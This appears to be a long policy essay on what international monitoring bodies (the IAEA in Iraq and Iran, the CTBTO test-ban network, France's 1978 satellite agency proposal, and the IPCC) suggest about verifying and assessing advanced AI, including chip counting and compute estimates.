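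Secrecy also limits what the agency gives out. It sends its reports on Iran to governments first, marked for official use only. The board released the report dated 4 June 2026 to the public six days later, and journalists often see such reports before then. But when Grossi signed an agreement on inspections with Iran in September 2025, he could describe it to the board only in general terms because such documents are not public, according to an IAEA statement (2025). Member governments thus learn the main findings without running a spy service, but most cannot examine the evidence behind every finding.

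### Iraq, 2002–2003

The best-known test of the agency's information came before the invasion of Iraq. The American and British governments suspected that Saddam Hussein had restarted the nuclear programme that inspectors had dismantled after the 1991 war. In November 2002 the Security Council demanded that Iraq give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access, which went well beyond ordinary safeguards. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, while a separate UN commission looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

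On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections at 141 sites had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The inspectors thought it unlikely that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, as American officials had alleged. The agency also concluded that documents appearing to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier.

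The Niger documents also show the harm the disclosure dilemma can do. The United States did not hand them over until February, weeks after the agency had asked for them. The inspectors then needed no secret sources to expose the forgery. If the inspectors had received the documents in the autumn, governments would have had months instead of days to consider the result.

The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke. Vice President Dick Cheney had said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong, and that the agency had underestimated Iraq before. The agency had in fact underestimated Iraq in the years before 1991. That failure had damaged its credibility with the US government, whose decision mattered most, although its methods had since improved. After the war, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted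 effort to restart it.

Accurate information did not prevent the war, but governments that opposed a second Security Council resolution authorising force could cite the inspectors' work, and the United States and Britain failed to win that resolution. Supporters of the war could still point to unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons, which nuclear findings could not settle. The agency could show that one reason for invading was probably false, but it could not make the American government treat that finding as decisive.

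### Iran since June 2025

The agency had the opposite difficulty in Iran, where it lost the access it relied on for information. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

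The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency reminded Iran at the end of July that the agency's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium had passed. After the September agreement in Cairo, inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, when the board passed another resolution, but let inspections continue at some undamaged sites. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station that was in early construction and had no nuclear material.

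At the bombed sites, inspectors had to rely on commercial satellite pictures. These showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its work in Iran once more. In June it reported that it had inspected the Bushehr power station, but it could not say where the enriched uranium was, how much remained or whether enrichment had stopped. It knew even less about centrifuges, because in February 2021, long before the bombing, Iran had stopped letting inspectors into the workshops that make them.

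Iran argues that the attacks changed the situation. In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to make sure nobody disclosed or misused what inspectors learned. The agency answers that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany add that, by the agency's own account, there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

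The agency has the stronger legal case, but Iran's worry has some basis. When a state tells inspectors where its plants are, it creates information that an enemy would want. Israel and the United States probably did not need the agency to find the large plants at Natanz and Fordow, which had been public knowledge for years. But a government deciding whether to declare a new site may still notice that the bombing began the day after Iran declared one. Inspection works only if the inspected state believes the information will not help someone attack it, and the agency cannot promise that on behalf of its members.

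On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The four Western governments behind the resolution said it completed a step that the Statute required after the June 2025 finding, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They acknowledged that the board had delayed this "mandatory action" for more than a year to give Iran time. The board evidently has considerable discretion over when to fulfil its duty to refer.

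After the IAEA referred Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed several rounds of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the 2026 referral and could veto any new sanctions. Eight days after that vote, they vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of existing sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi urged Iran at a Security Council meeting in October to grant immediate access, but that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic.

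By 19 November, the agency had gone about 17 months without verifying material that it aims to check every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) describes that day's board meeting, where the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and Grossi reported that the only inspections in the last quarter had taken place at Bushehr. Every government knows that the uranium is unaccounted for and roughly how much there was. The agency can report this gap only because Iran once had to declare the material and let inspectors weigh it. No one outside the frontier companies and a few agencies knows as much about unreleased AI models.

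### What would be different for AI

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually want an agency that could set or verify standards. Even an agency that only inspected and reported would differ from the IAEA, starting with what its inspectors would count. Advanced chips are the best candidate. They are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a large training run needs thousands of them, so a register of chips could work somewhat like a register of uranium. But it would be hard to say how many chips are too many. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is today, while better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, matching a model that just reached a reporting threshold in 2026 would take only an eighth of that computing in 2029. Inspectors could test capability directly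 through evaluations, but states have not agreed on a score that indicates a danger comparable to that of one bomb.

Material accountancy cannot detect the copying of an AI model. If someone takes 42 kg of Iran's 60% enriched uranium, an inspector can discover the loss by weighing what remains. If someone copies a model's parameters, the original stays in place and nothing is missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, counting copies is pointless. Anyone who copies a model still needs hardware to run it, which is another reason to count chips, but running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it.

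AI capability is also hard to see from outside. Seismic stations in other countries can record a nuclear test, and a cotton cloth can pick up particles left by enrichment. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its electricity use gives some idea of its size. But a centre training a model to find software flaws may look much like one serving a chatbot, just as the pictures of Isfahan showed traffic but not cargo. Inspectors would need to examine records on the machines or test the model itself, which would require the owner's cooperation or a legal right to enter.

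Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls verification technically almost impossible in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users, and the speed with which dual-use technology spreads into other systems. He was responding to a proposal for a comprehensive ban, and these are good reasons to doubt that anyone could enforce one. They are weaker objections to an agency that reported on the largest training runs. It would have to follow a few companies and their data centres, not every chatbot user, though secrecy would still be a serious problem.

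Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI than private ownership. Private companies run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit commercial chemical factories. In both cases a state signs the treaty and then requires its companies to comply. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium without learning how to build a better centrifuge, but someone who examines a frontier model closely may learn the methods or parameters that make it valuable. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. They expect states to accept more openness about AI only if governments see the risks as large enough.

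Nuclear safeguards also apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian plants to open to inspection. An AI agency on the same terms would have the right to inspect Brazil and Kenya but not the United States or China, where most of the frontier models are. To be useful, it would have to inspect mainly its most powerful members.

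Those members would want something in return. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly because they received help with nuclear power and medicine, and partly because their neighbours accepted it too. Countries that sold reactors could also make safeguards a condition of the sale. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise attract members by sharing safe uses of the technology. This might well persuade a country with no frontier developer, but the United States already has the models. The United States and China each lack reliable knowledge of what the other is building, so reports on each other may be the only benefit large enough to interest them. Suppliers also have less leverage over the United States than reactor sellers had over their customers. American developers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their chips, but the Netherlands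 and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

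## Shared monitoring data: the nuclear test-ban network and the 1978 satellite agency proposal

Governments can collect some evidence about weapons without sending inspectors into another country. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and a satellite can photograph a missile base. But global networks of sensors and satellites are expensive, and for much of the Cold War only the United States and the Soviet Union could afford them. Two projects were meant to give other states the same kind of information. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) built a worldwide network and shares its data with every country that has signed the treaty. France proposed the other project, an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, in 1978. The UN studied the proposal, but the agency was never created.

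### The test-ban network

The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. By early 2026, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified it. It is not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it, and nine of them have not. The nine include the United States and China, which have signed the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. The CTBTO is therefore still formally a preparatory commission, but its monitoring network has been running for years.

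The network uses four technologies. Seismic stations measure waves in the ground and are the main way to detect an underground test. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that 11 stations are enough for the whole world. Infrasound stations pick up sound in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters and check it for radioactive particles, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. Rock usually traps the particles from an underground test, but gases such as xenon can leak out through cracks, so half of the radionuclide stations are also due to get gas detectors.

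The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the network at the end of 2025. A station is certified if it meets the organisation's technical standards.

| Technology | Planned stations | Certified stations |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

The plan also includes 16 laboratories that analyse samples, and places the whole system in 89 countries, some of which distrust each other. China hosts several stations, including the only infrasound station that the CTBTO certified in 2025.

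The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where computers pick out signals above the background noise and match signals from different stations to a single event. The arrival times show where the event happened. Near the surface, the fastest seismic waves travel at roughly 6 km a second and a slower type at about 3.5 km a second. If an event is 210 km from a station, the first waves arrive after 35 seconds and the slower ones after 60. An analyst can work out the distance from that 25-second gap, and distances from three stations fix the location. The same method works over longer distances, where the waves travel deeper and faster.

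The computers produce a first list of events within about two hours and revise it as more data arrive. Analysts then check the list, remove false events, add missed ones and issue a reviewed bulletin some days later. They also flag events that are clearly natural, such as those too deep for anyone to have drilled there. Air samples take longer, because a station spends about a day collecting particles, a day letting natural radioactivity fade and another day measuring what is left. If the sample contains something unusual, weather models help trace where the air came from.

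The organisation never declares that a country has carried out a nuclear test. The treaty leaves that judgement to states, which all receive the same data and bulletins. *The power of verification* (2025), a blog post marking the International Day against Nuclear Tests, credits this arrangement with building confidence. The arrangement also protects the organisation from having to vote on whether one of its members is lying.

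### From tremor to attribution: North Korea, 2013

When North Korea conducted its third nuclear test, on 12 February 2013, seismic stations around the world recorded a tremor of about magnitude 5. Signatories received the first automatic estimates of its time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Analysts later located it to within about 8 km, in the area of the country's two earlier tests. The event was shallow, and its waves resembled those of an explosion, which pushes outward in all directions, rather than those of an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slide past each other.

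This was strong evidence of a large explosion, but seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. The gas detectors found nothing until 55 days after the test, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km from the test site, picked up two types of radioactive xenon. The amount of xenon-133 halves roughly every five days and that of xenon-131m roughly every 12, so the ratio between them changes over time and indicates how long ago they formed. The ratio at Takasaki fitted a nuclear explosion in mid-February, and weather models showed that the gas could have come from the North Korean site. By then it was too late to tell whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

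The UN Security Council had already condemned the test on 7 March, a month before the xenon arrived. The decision was easy because North Korea had announced the test. If it had not, states would have had to judge from the seismic record, the location and their own intelligence.

### Help for states with few seismologists

Equal access to the data is of little use to a government that cannot interpret them. Signatories can set up a national data centre, an office that receives readings and bulletins from Vienna, analyses them and advises the government. Through its National Data Centres for All programme, the CTBTO aims to ensure that every signatory can do this. In 2025 two countries opened new centres, and the organisation installed computer systems in several others. It also runs courses and expert meetings, often in participants' own languages. The CTBTO has announced that its next workshop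 for national data centres will run from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Montevideo.

Two new centres in a year is slow progress, and a civil servant needs more than a course to become a seismologist. But the same data help with tsunami warnings and earthquake monitoring, so a country has a reason to keep its analysts employed even when nobody is testing nuclear weapons. A small country can also share the work with neighbours or a university.

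Funding is a larger worry. The CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life, and more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. Yet late that year its members decided not to increase its budget for 2026 and 2027, even for inflation.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, said that China had prepared tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling to hide its activities, according to Antiwar.com's *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim of Chinese Test*. Decoupling means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, where the air absorbs much of the shock before it reaches the rock. When the United States tried this in a salt cavity in Mississippi in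 1966, the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than normal.

The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, replied the same day. He said in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. He also said that the network had not detected any event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date in question, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this.

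On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that he put the event at 9:18 Greenwich time and its magnitude at about 2.75. A seismic station in the CTBTO's network, in Kazakhstan, had recorded it. Yeaw argued that the signal pointed to "a singular explosion", not mining or an earthquake, according to Arise News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

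In a second statement, dated 17 February and also published by the CTBTO (2026), Floyd reported that the network had in fact detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are about 60 km apart, although location estimates for such weak events are often imprecise. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, so the network's data alone could not reliably show what had caused them.

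A rough calculation shows why. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes).

The formula gives a magnitude of 4.2 for an explosion of 500 tonnes, and a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to only about 5 tonnes. If decoupling had weakened the signal by a factor of 70, the real yield would have been nearly 400 tonnes, which is in the range DiNanno described. But a 5-tonne chemical explosion or a small earthquake would produce a signal of the same size, so the magnitude is compatible with both the accusation and an innocent explanation. The formula is also unreliable for events this weak.

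The two statements do not contradict each other, but the first could easily be misread as a finding that no test had taken place, when the network could not have identified a small or muffled one. On 11 February, before the second statement, China's ambassador in Vienna cited the first in rejecting the charge, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported. The organisation had also raised expectations in October 2025, when Floyd declared in a statement by the CTBTO (2025) that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion". The organisation added a numerical limit to this claim only when the dispute began.

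Neither government is neutral. In October 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would test its own weapons on an equal basis with other countries, and DiNanno brought this up just before he accused China. China would have reason to deny a secret test. The treaty would let members settle such disputes by voting to send inspectors to search the area, but only after it enters into force, which requires both the United States and China to ratify it.

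The accusation prompted further work. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that the two governments have held quiet talks about China's arsenal and American doubts over its compliance. According to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026), the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel on 30 September to imitate a decoupled test and improve its ability to detect one.

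Shared data limited the dispute but did not resolve it. Any signatory could ask its own seismologists to compare the Kazakh station's record for 9:18 that morning with what Yeaw had claimed. In December 2026, no government outside a small circle could make a similar check of the warning about encryption. Signatories with the same shared data still did not have the same knowledge, since the United States also has its own sensors, satellites and spies, and it did not publish everything behind the charge that China had prepared larger tests.

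### France's proposal for a satellite agency

In 1978 France proposed that the United Nations set up an international agency to share satellite photographs, much as the test-ban network now shares seismic data. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing presented the idea at a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament, and the French Government (1978) set out the details in a memorandum. Two countries could already photograph any place on Earth whenever they chose, and they used the pictures to check their arms agreements with each other. The proposed agency would collect, process and distribute such information to monitor disarmament treaties and investigate crises.

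Austria made the best case for the satellite agency among the government replies published in the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979). Austria argued that nuclear weapons endangered every country, but almost none could observe where those weapons were. It also argued that in a crisis, a superpower that expected the worst of its rival might misread its own satellite images and start a war by mistake, and that an independent agency could offer a second opinion.

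A group of 13 government experts, none of them from a superpower, then examined the plan. Their preliminary conclusions appeared in a second United Nations report of the same title (1979). They estimated that the agency would need images with a resolution of 3 to 5 metres to detect large weapons and facilities, and about half a metre to identify most types of weapon. Civilian satellites could not yet achieve either resolution, although the experts expected them to improve.

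Their full report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), ran to 120 pages. Dorn (1987), who argues for such an agency in the book *Peacekeeping Satellites*, summarises the report's estimates for the three stages France had suggested.

| Stage | What the agency would have | Estimated cost in 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|
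| 1 | A centre to analyse images that states supplied | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any images it had to buy |
| 2 | Ground stations receiving data directly from states' satellites | $60–80 million to build ten |
| 3 | Its own satellites | $300–400 million each, or about $1 billion for three |

A full programme for one manoeuvrable satellite that could take close-up pictures would cost $1.5 billion over ten years, including research and ground facilities. The experts concluded that the agency was feasible, that no international law forbade it, and that even the most expensive version would cost well under 1% of the world's annual arms spending.

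The proposed satellite agency would not have been able to check everything. *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law* (Ushioda, 1992), a thesis on the legal questions, went through the main treaties one by one. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons on the seabed was the best legal fit because it already allowed verification through the United Nations, but satellites would have had great difficulty seeing a violation there. Under France's plan, a state that suspected another could ask the agency to investigate, but the agency would have needed the suspect's consent, even though satellites can photograph a country without it. The Security Council could have ordered an investigation, but any permanent member could have vetoed it.

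### Why nobody built it

The United States told the UN in 1979 that the proposed satellite agency was "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that members would quarrel over where to point the cameras and what the pictures meant. Deciding by consensus would paralyse the agency, and states would not accept the result of a vote on matters of national security. An agency without its own satellites would depend on pictures selected by governments, which would withhold any that revealed how good their cameras were. Analysts would also need information from other sources, which an international staff would not have. It also said the cost might equal the entire UN budget.

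The cost argument was the weakest, since the experts' $1.5 billion programme averages $150 million a year and the UN's regular budget was then more than $500 million, although one satellite could not have watched every crisis. The objection about selected pictures was sound, but the United States would have been one of the two governments selecting them. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA at the time, later gave a simpler reason, which Dorn quotes: "We wanted exclusive control over the data". By 1985 Turner thought this had been a mistake, and he proposed that the United States share pictures from its older satellites through a new agency. Some would arrive on a regular schedule, regardless of whose activities they showed.

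The Soviet Union and the United States both abstained in the first two General Assembly votes, in 1978 and 1979. In 1982 the Soviet Union voted against the next step, while the United States abstained again. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9. Dorn reports that the Soviet government objected to monitoring that was not tied to actual disarmament, and still questioned the agency's legal status. This opposition was consistent with the Soviet Union's decades-long treatment of foreign inspection as espionage.

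The proposal won large majorities in the General Assembly, but not the support of the United States and the Soviet Union, whose satellite pictures the first stage depended on. Without that stage, the agency would have had to start with the most expensive part. In 1983 the UN Secretary-General noted that the agency would need a legal framework, which meant a treaty, but no government took up the task. France went on to build its own satellites, including military ones in the 1990s. Other countries that could have paid for an international agency could also build their own satellites, which left the proposal with many supporters who could not afford it.

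The test-ban network avoided most of these problems. Many countries already had seismologists, and sharing seismic records does not reveal the design of a spy satellite. The sensors were also used to answer one clear question for one treaty, whereas the satellite agency would have had to choose equipment for treaties that did not yet exist, as the United States had complained.

### Commercial satellites

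The monopoly France had complained about did not last. In 1986 France launched SPOT, a civilian satellite whose pictures went on sale the following year, according to *The 1986 United Nations Principles on Remote Sensing Dealing with the Dual-Use Nature* (2020). Japan, India, the European Space Agency and Canada followed with their own by 1995. SPOT could distinguish details about 10 metres across. In 1999 an American company launched a satellite that could distinguish details 1 metre across, and by 2014 another satellite had reached about 30 centimetres, finer than the half-metre the UN experts had wanted for identifying weapons.

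Newspapers, researchers and small governments can now buy the kind of satellite images that only two intelligence services had in 1978. The first stage of France's plan also exists in another form, in European Union and United Nations centres where analysts interpret satellite images, many of them commercial. But buyers still depend on the sellers and on the sellers' governments. In March 2025, while Ukraine was at war, the United States temporarily cut off its access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. The order that shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models in June 2026 similarly cut off people who had come to rely on an American supplier.

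### What carries over to AI

An unreleased AI model produces no signal like a seismic wave for outsiders to detect, and most of the evidence about it stays inside the company. But once someone uses a model to cause harm, outsiders can detect signs of it. A bank hit by an AI-run cyberattack has traces of the attack on its own machines, and an informing body could collect such traces from many countries, as the CTBTO collects seismic data. That would help governments recognise a new kind of attack, but only after it had begun.

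Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to commercial satellite images, since any government with the hardware and staff can examine them without asking the developer. They provide a minimum estimate of what the best closed models can do. If an open-weight model can find a certain kind of software flaw, a government should assume that the best closed models can find it too. Those models may also find flaws that the open-weight model misses, because they are usually ahead. A satellite image shows the actual base that a government is worried about, whereas an open-weight model is only indirect evidence about a closed model that the government cannot examine.

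Public data on chips and data centres help to estimate the maximum computing power available for a training run. Suppose satellite pictures and electricity permits indicate that a data centre can draw one gigawatt. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site can run about 700,000 of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, no training run there could use more than roughly 2 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. An informing body could publish such estimates for every large site, using the same method for American and Chinese companies. It could not tell from them whether the owner had trained a model there or how capable that model was.

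Giving every government the same data and letting each draw its own conclusions would work very well for chip counts, accident reports and test scores, and the body would not have to accuse anyone. It would work badly for information that, unlike a seismic record, is dangerous to share. A full record of how a model broke into a bank's network, for example, could serve as instructions for doing it again. Most governments would have to accept a summary of such evidence from someone who had seen the original, so they would again have to decide whom to trust.

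An AI body would also need to state its detection limits before a dispute, which the CTBTO did only partly. If the body tested a model for a week and found no way to make the model help with a biological weapon, it should report how long it tested, what access it had and which methods it left out. Otherwise a developer could cite the result as proof of safety, much as China's ambassador cited a network that could not have identified a small test.

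The satellite proposal suggests that an AI monitoring body could start with information already available without a frontier developer's permission, such as open-weight models, public records of data centres and reports from victims of attacks. The first stage of France's plan depended on pictures from the two governments least willing to provide them, and an AI body that began by asking for unreleased models would face the same problem. Analysts who had learned to work with the available information would be ready if a company or its home government later offered more.

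## The climate panel and the proposals to build one for AI

Most proposals for an international scientific body on AI start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the panel in 1988, and about 195 governments belonged to it at the start of 2026. Its authors read published research, with no inspectors or satellites of their own, and write down what scientists know about climate change and how sure they are. Governments then approve a summary line by line. The panel's rules require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", so they can compare the effects of a carbon tax and a ban on coal but cannot recommend either.

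### How the panel writes a report

The panel works in cycles of several years. In each cycle, one working group reports on the physical science, a second on impacts and adaptation, and a third on mitigation, which means cutting emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings.

Governments are involved from the start. They elect the panel's bureau, a committee of scientists that runs the cycle. They also nominate experts for a scoping meeting, where participants draft an outline of the chapters for governments to approve. Governments and observer organisations, such as universities, then nominate authors. The bureau chooses among the nominees based on expertise and a balance of regions and of men and women. The panel does not pay its authors.

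Outside experts review the first full draft. An older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally gives them eight weeks, and never less than six. Experts and governments both review the second draft, and governments also comment on the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists read. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent report, drawing on 14,000 papers. That report, the 2021 volume on physical science, received 78,007 review comments.

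Finally, delegates meet to approve the summary. Each sentence appears on a screen, any government can object, and the authors suggest new wording until nobody objects. Every change must be consistent with the full report, so governments can weaken or delete a sentence but should not be able to add one that the chapters contradict. Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, without negotiating them. According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance means that the chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. After that, authors can change the chapters only to make minor edits or to match the approved summary.

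Government influence begins before the approval session. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, traces it from the election of the bureau through the outline, the nomination of authors and the reviews. Governments often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. A country with one climate official cannot have specialists read it overnight, as a country with a large climate ministry can.

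### What approval buys and what it costs

Because every government present has agreed to the summary, none can easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. In 2021 governments including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States approved a statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's timetable (April 2026) that this helped in the first "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, completed in 2023. He said IPCC authors took part in the discussions and pushed back when countries made claims that the reports did not support.

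A government can still disown a summary it has approved, although contradicting its earlier consent is embarrassing. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. The United States had said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. In 2025 President Trump called climate change a "con job", although his predecessor's officials had approved the 2021 summary.

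Getting governments to agree often means weakening the wording. In 1995 Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates objected to a draft that described human influence on the climate as "appreciable", and the meeting settled on "discernible". In 2014 delegates in Berlin deleted about three quarters of the summary's draft section on international cooperation, according to the economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter it summarized. The full chapter remained, but far fewer officials read the chapters than the summary.

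The process is also slow. The dates below come from Carbon Brief, and each cycle's length is measured from its start to its synthesis report.

| Cycle | Start | Timetable agreed | Synthesis report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | June 1989 | August 1990 | 1.8 years |
| Second | February 1992 | June 1993 | December 1995 | 3.8 years |
| Third | September 1997 | October 1998 | September 2001 | 4.0 years |
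| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2003 | November 2007 | 5.6 years |
| Fifth | April 2008 | October 2009 | November 2014 | 6.6 years |
| Sixth | October 2015 | September 2017 | March 2023 | 7.4 years |
| Seventh | July 2023 | Not by December 2026 | Due in 2029 | At least 5.5 years |

Line-by-line approval explains only part of this, since an approval session usually lasts a week or two. Drafting and review take most of the time, and there is far more research to read than in 1990. The pandemic and an unusual number of extra reports also lengthened the sixth cycle. Governments must agree on the schedule by consensus too, and they have not done so in the current cycle.

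### The current cycle and the American withdrawal

Governments disagree about whether the three working group reports should appear before the second global stocktake, which ends at a summit in November 2028 and will guide the next round of national climate targets. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time.

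Those who want a slower schedule argue that poorer countries have few people to review long drafts, especially when the review periods for different reports overlap. A later deadline would also let the reports include more research from developing countries, where scientists face greater obstacles to publishing. Those who want the earlier deadline reply that a report on climate policy will be much less useful if it arrives just after governments have reviewed their policies. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate. Both can be true, since a country that wants late reports can easily make the same argument as one that needs more time.

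Governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable for the reports. They also left without a budget for the rest of the cycle, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) about the meeting. They did narrow the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). The physical science report would come out in April or May 2028 under all four. Under two of them, the other reports would come out by October 2028, in time for the summit. A third would delay the mitigation report until February 2029, and the slowest would delay both the impacts and mitigation reports until the middle of that year.

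Early on 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off choosing a timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready in 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. He called the talks encouraging, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's press release "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

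The United States is not part of this argument because it is leaving the panel. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* reports that the US delegation pulled out of the panel's February 2025 session days before it began. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered officials to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity and the UN climate convention (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). American scientists can still write for the panel, because universities with observer status can nominate them.

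The withdrawal had also put the panel's budget under significant pressure by March, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). The panel relies heavily on voluntary contributions from governments, and its trust fund pays for meetings, translation and the participation of experts from developing countries. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), on that month's session in Bangkok, describes a scenario of severe cuts in which the panel would hold all its meetings online. Sweden promised to raise its contribution by 150%. If other governments do not also give more, the experts who most need help with travel would be among the first to lose it.

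### Who writes and who attends

Authorship has become more geographically balanced. When the panel chose authors for the sixth cycle in 2018, 44% came from developing countries and countries with economies in transition, by its own count. In 2025 the figure was 51%. These countries have more than four fifths of the world's people, so they are still underrepresented. The research that the panel assesses is much less balanced. The journalist Ayesha Tandon examined the 100 most-cited climate papers of 2016 to 2020 and found that fewer than 1% of their authors worked in Africa. The panel's authors from developing countries still have to assess a literature written mostly in Europe and North America.

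Attendance is uneven too. About 330 delegates from just over 100 countries went to the Bangkok session, so nearly half of the panel's members may have sent nobody. The timetable was not on the provisional agenda, but India, Saudi Arabia and others had it added on the first day. By then, some countries with little money had decided to skip the meeting. Many small island states missed the debate about when they would get the science they had been asking for.

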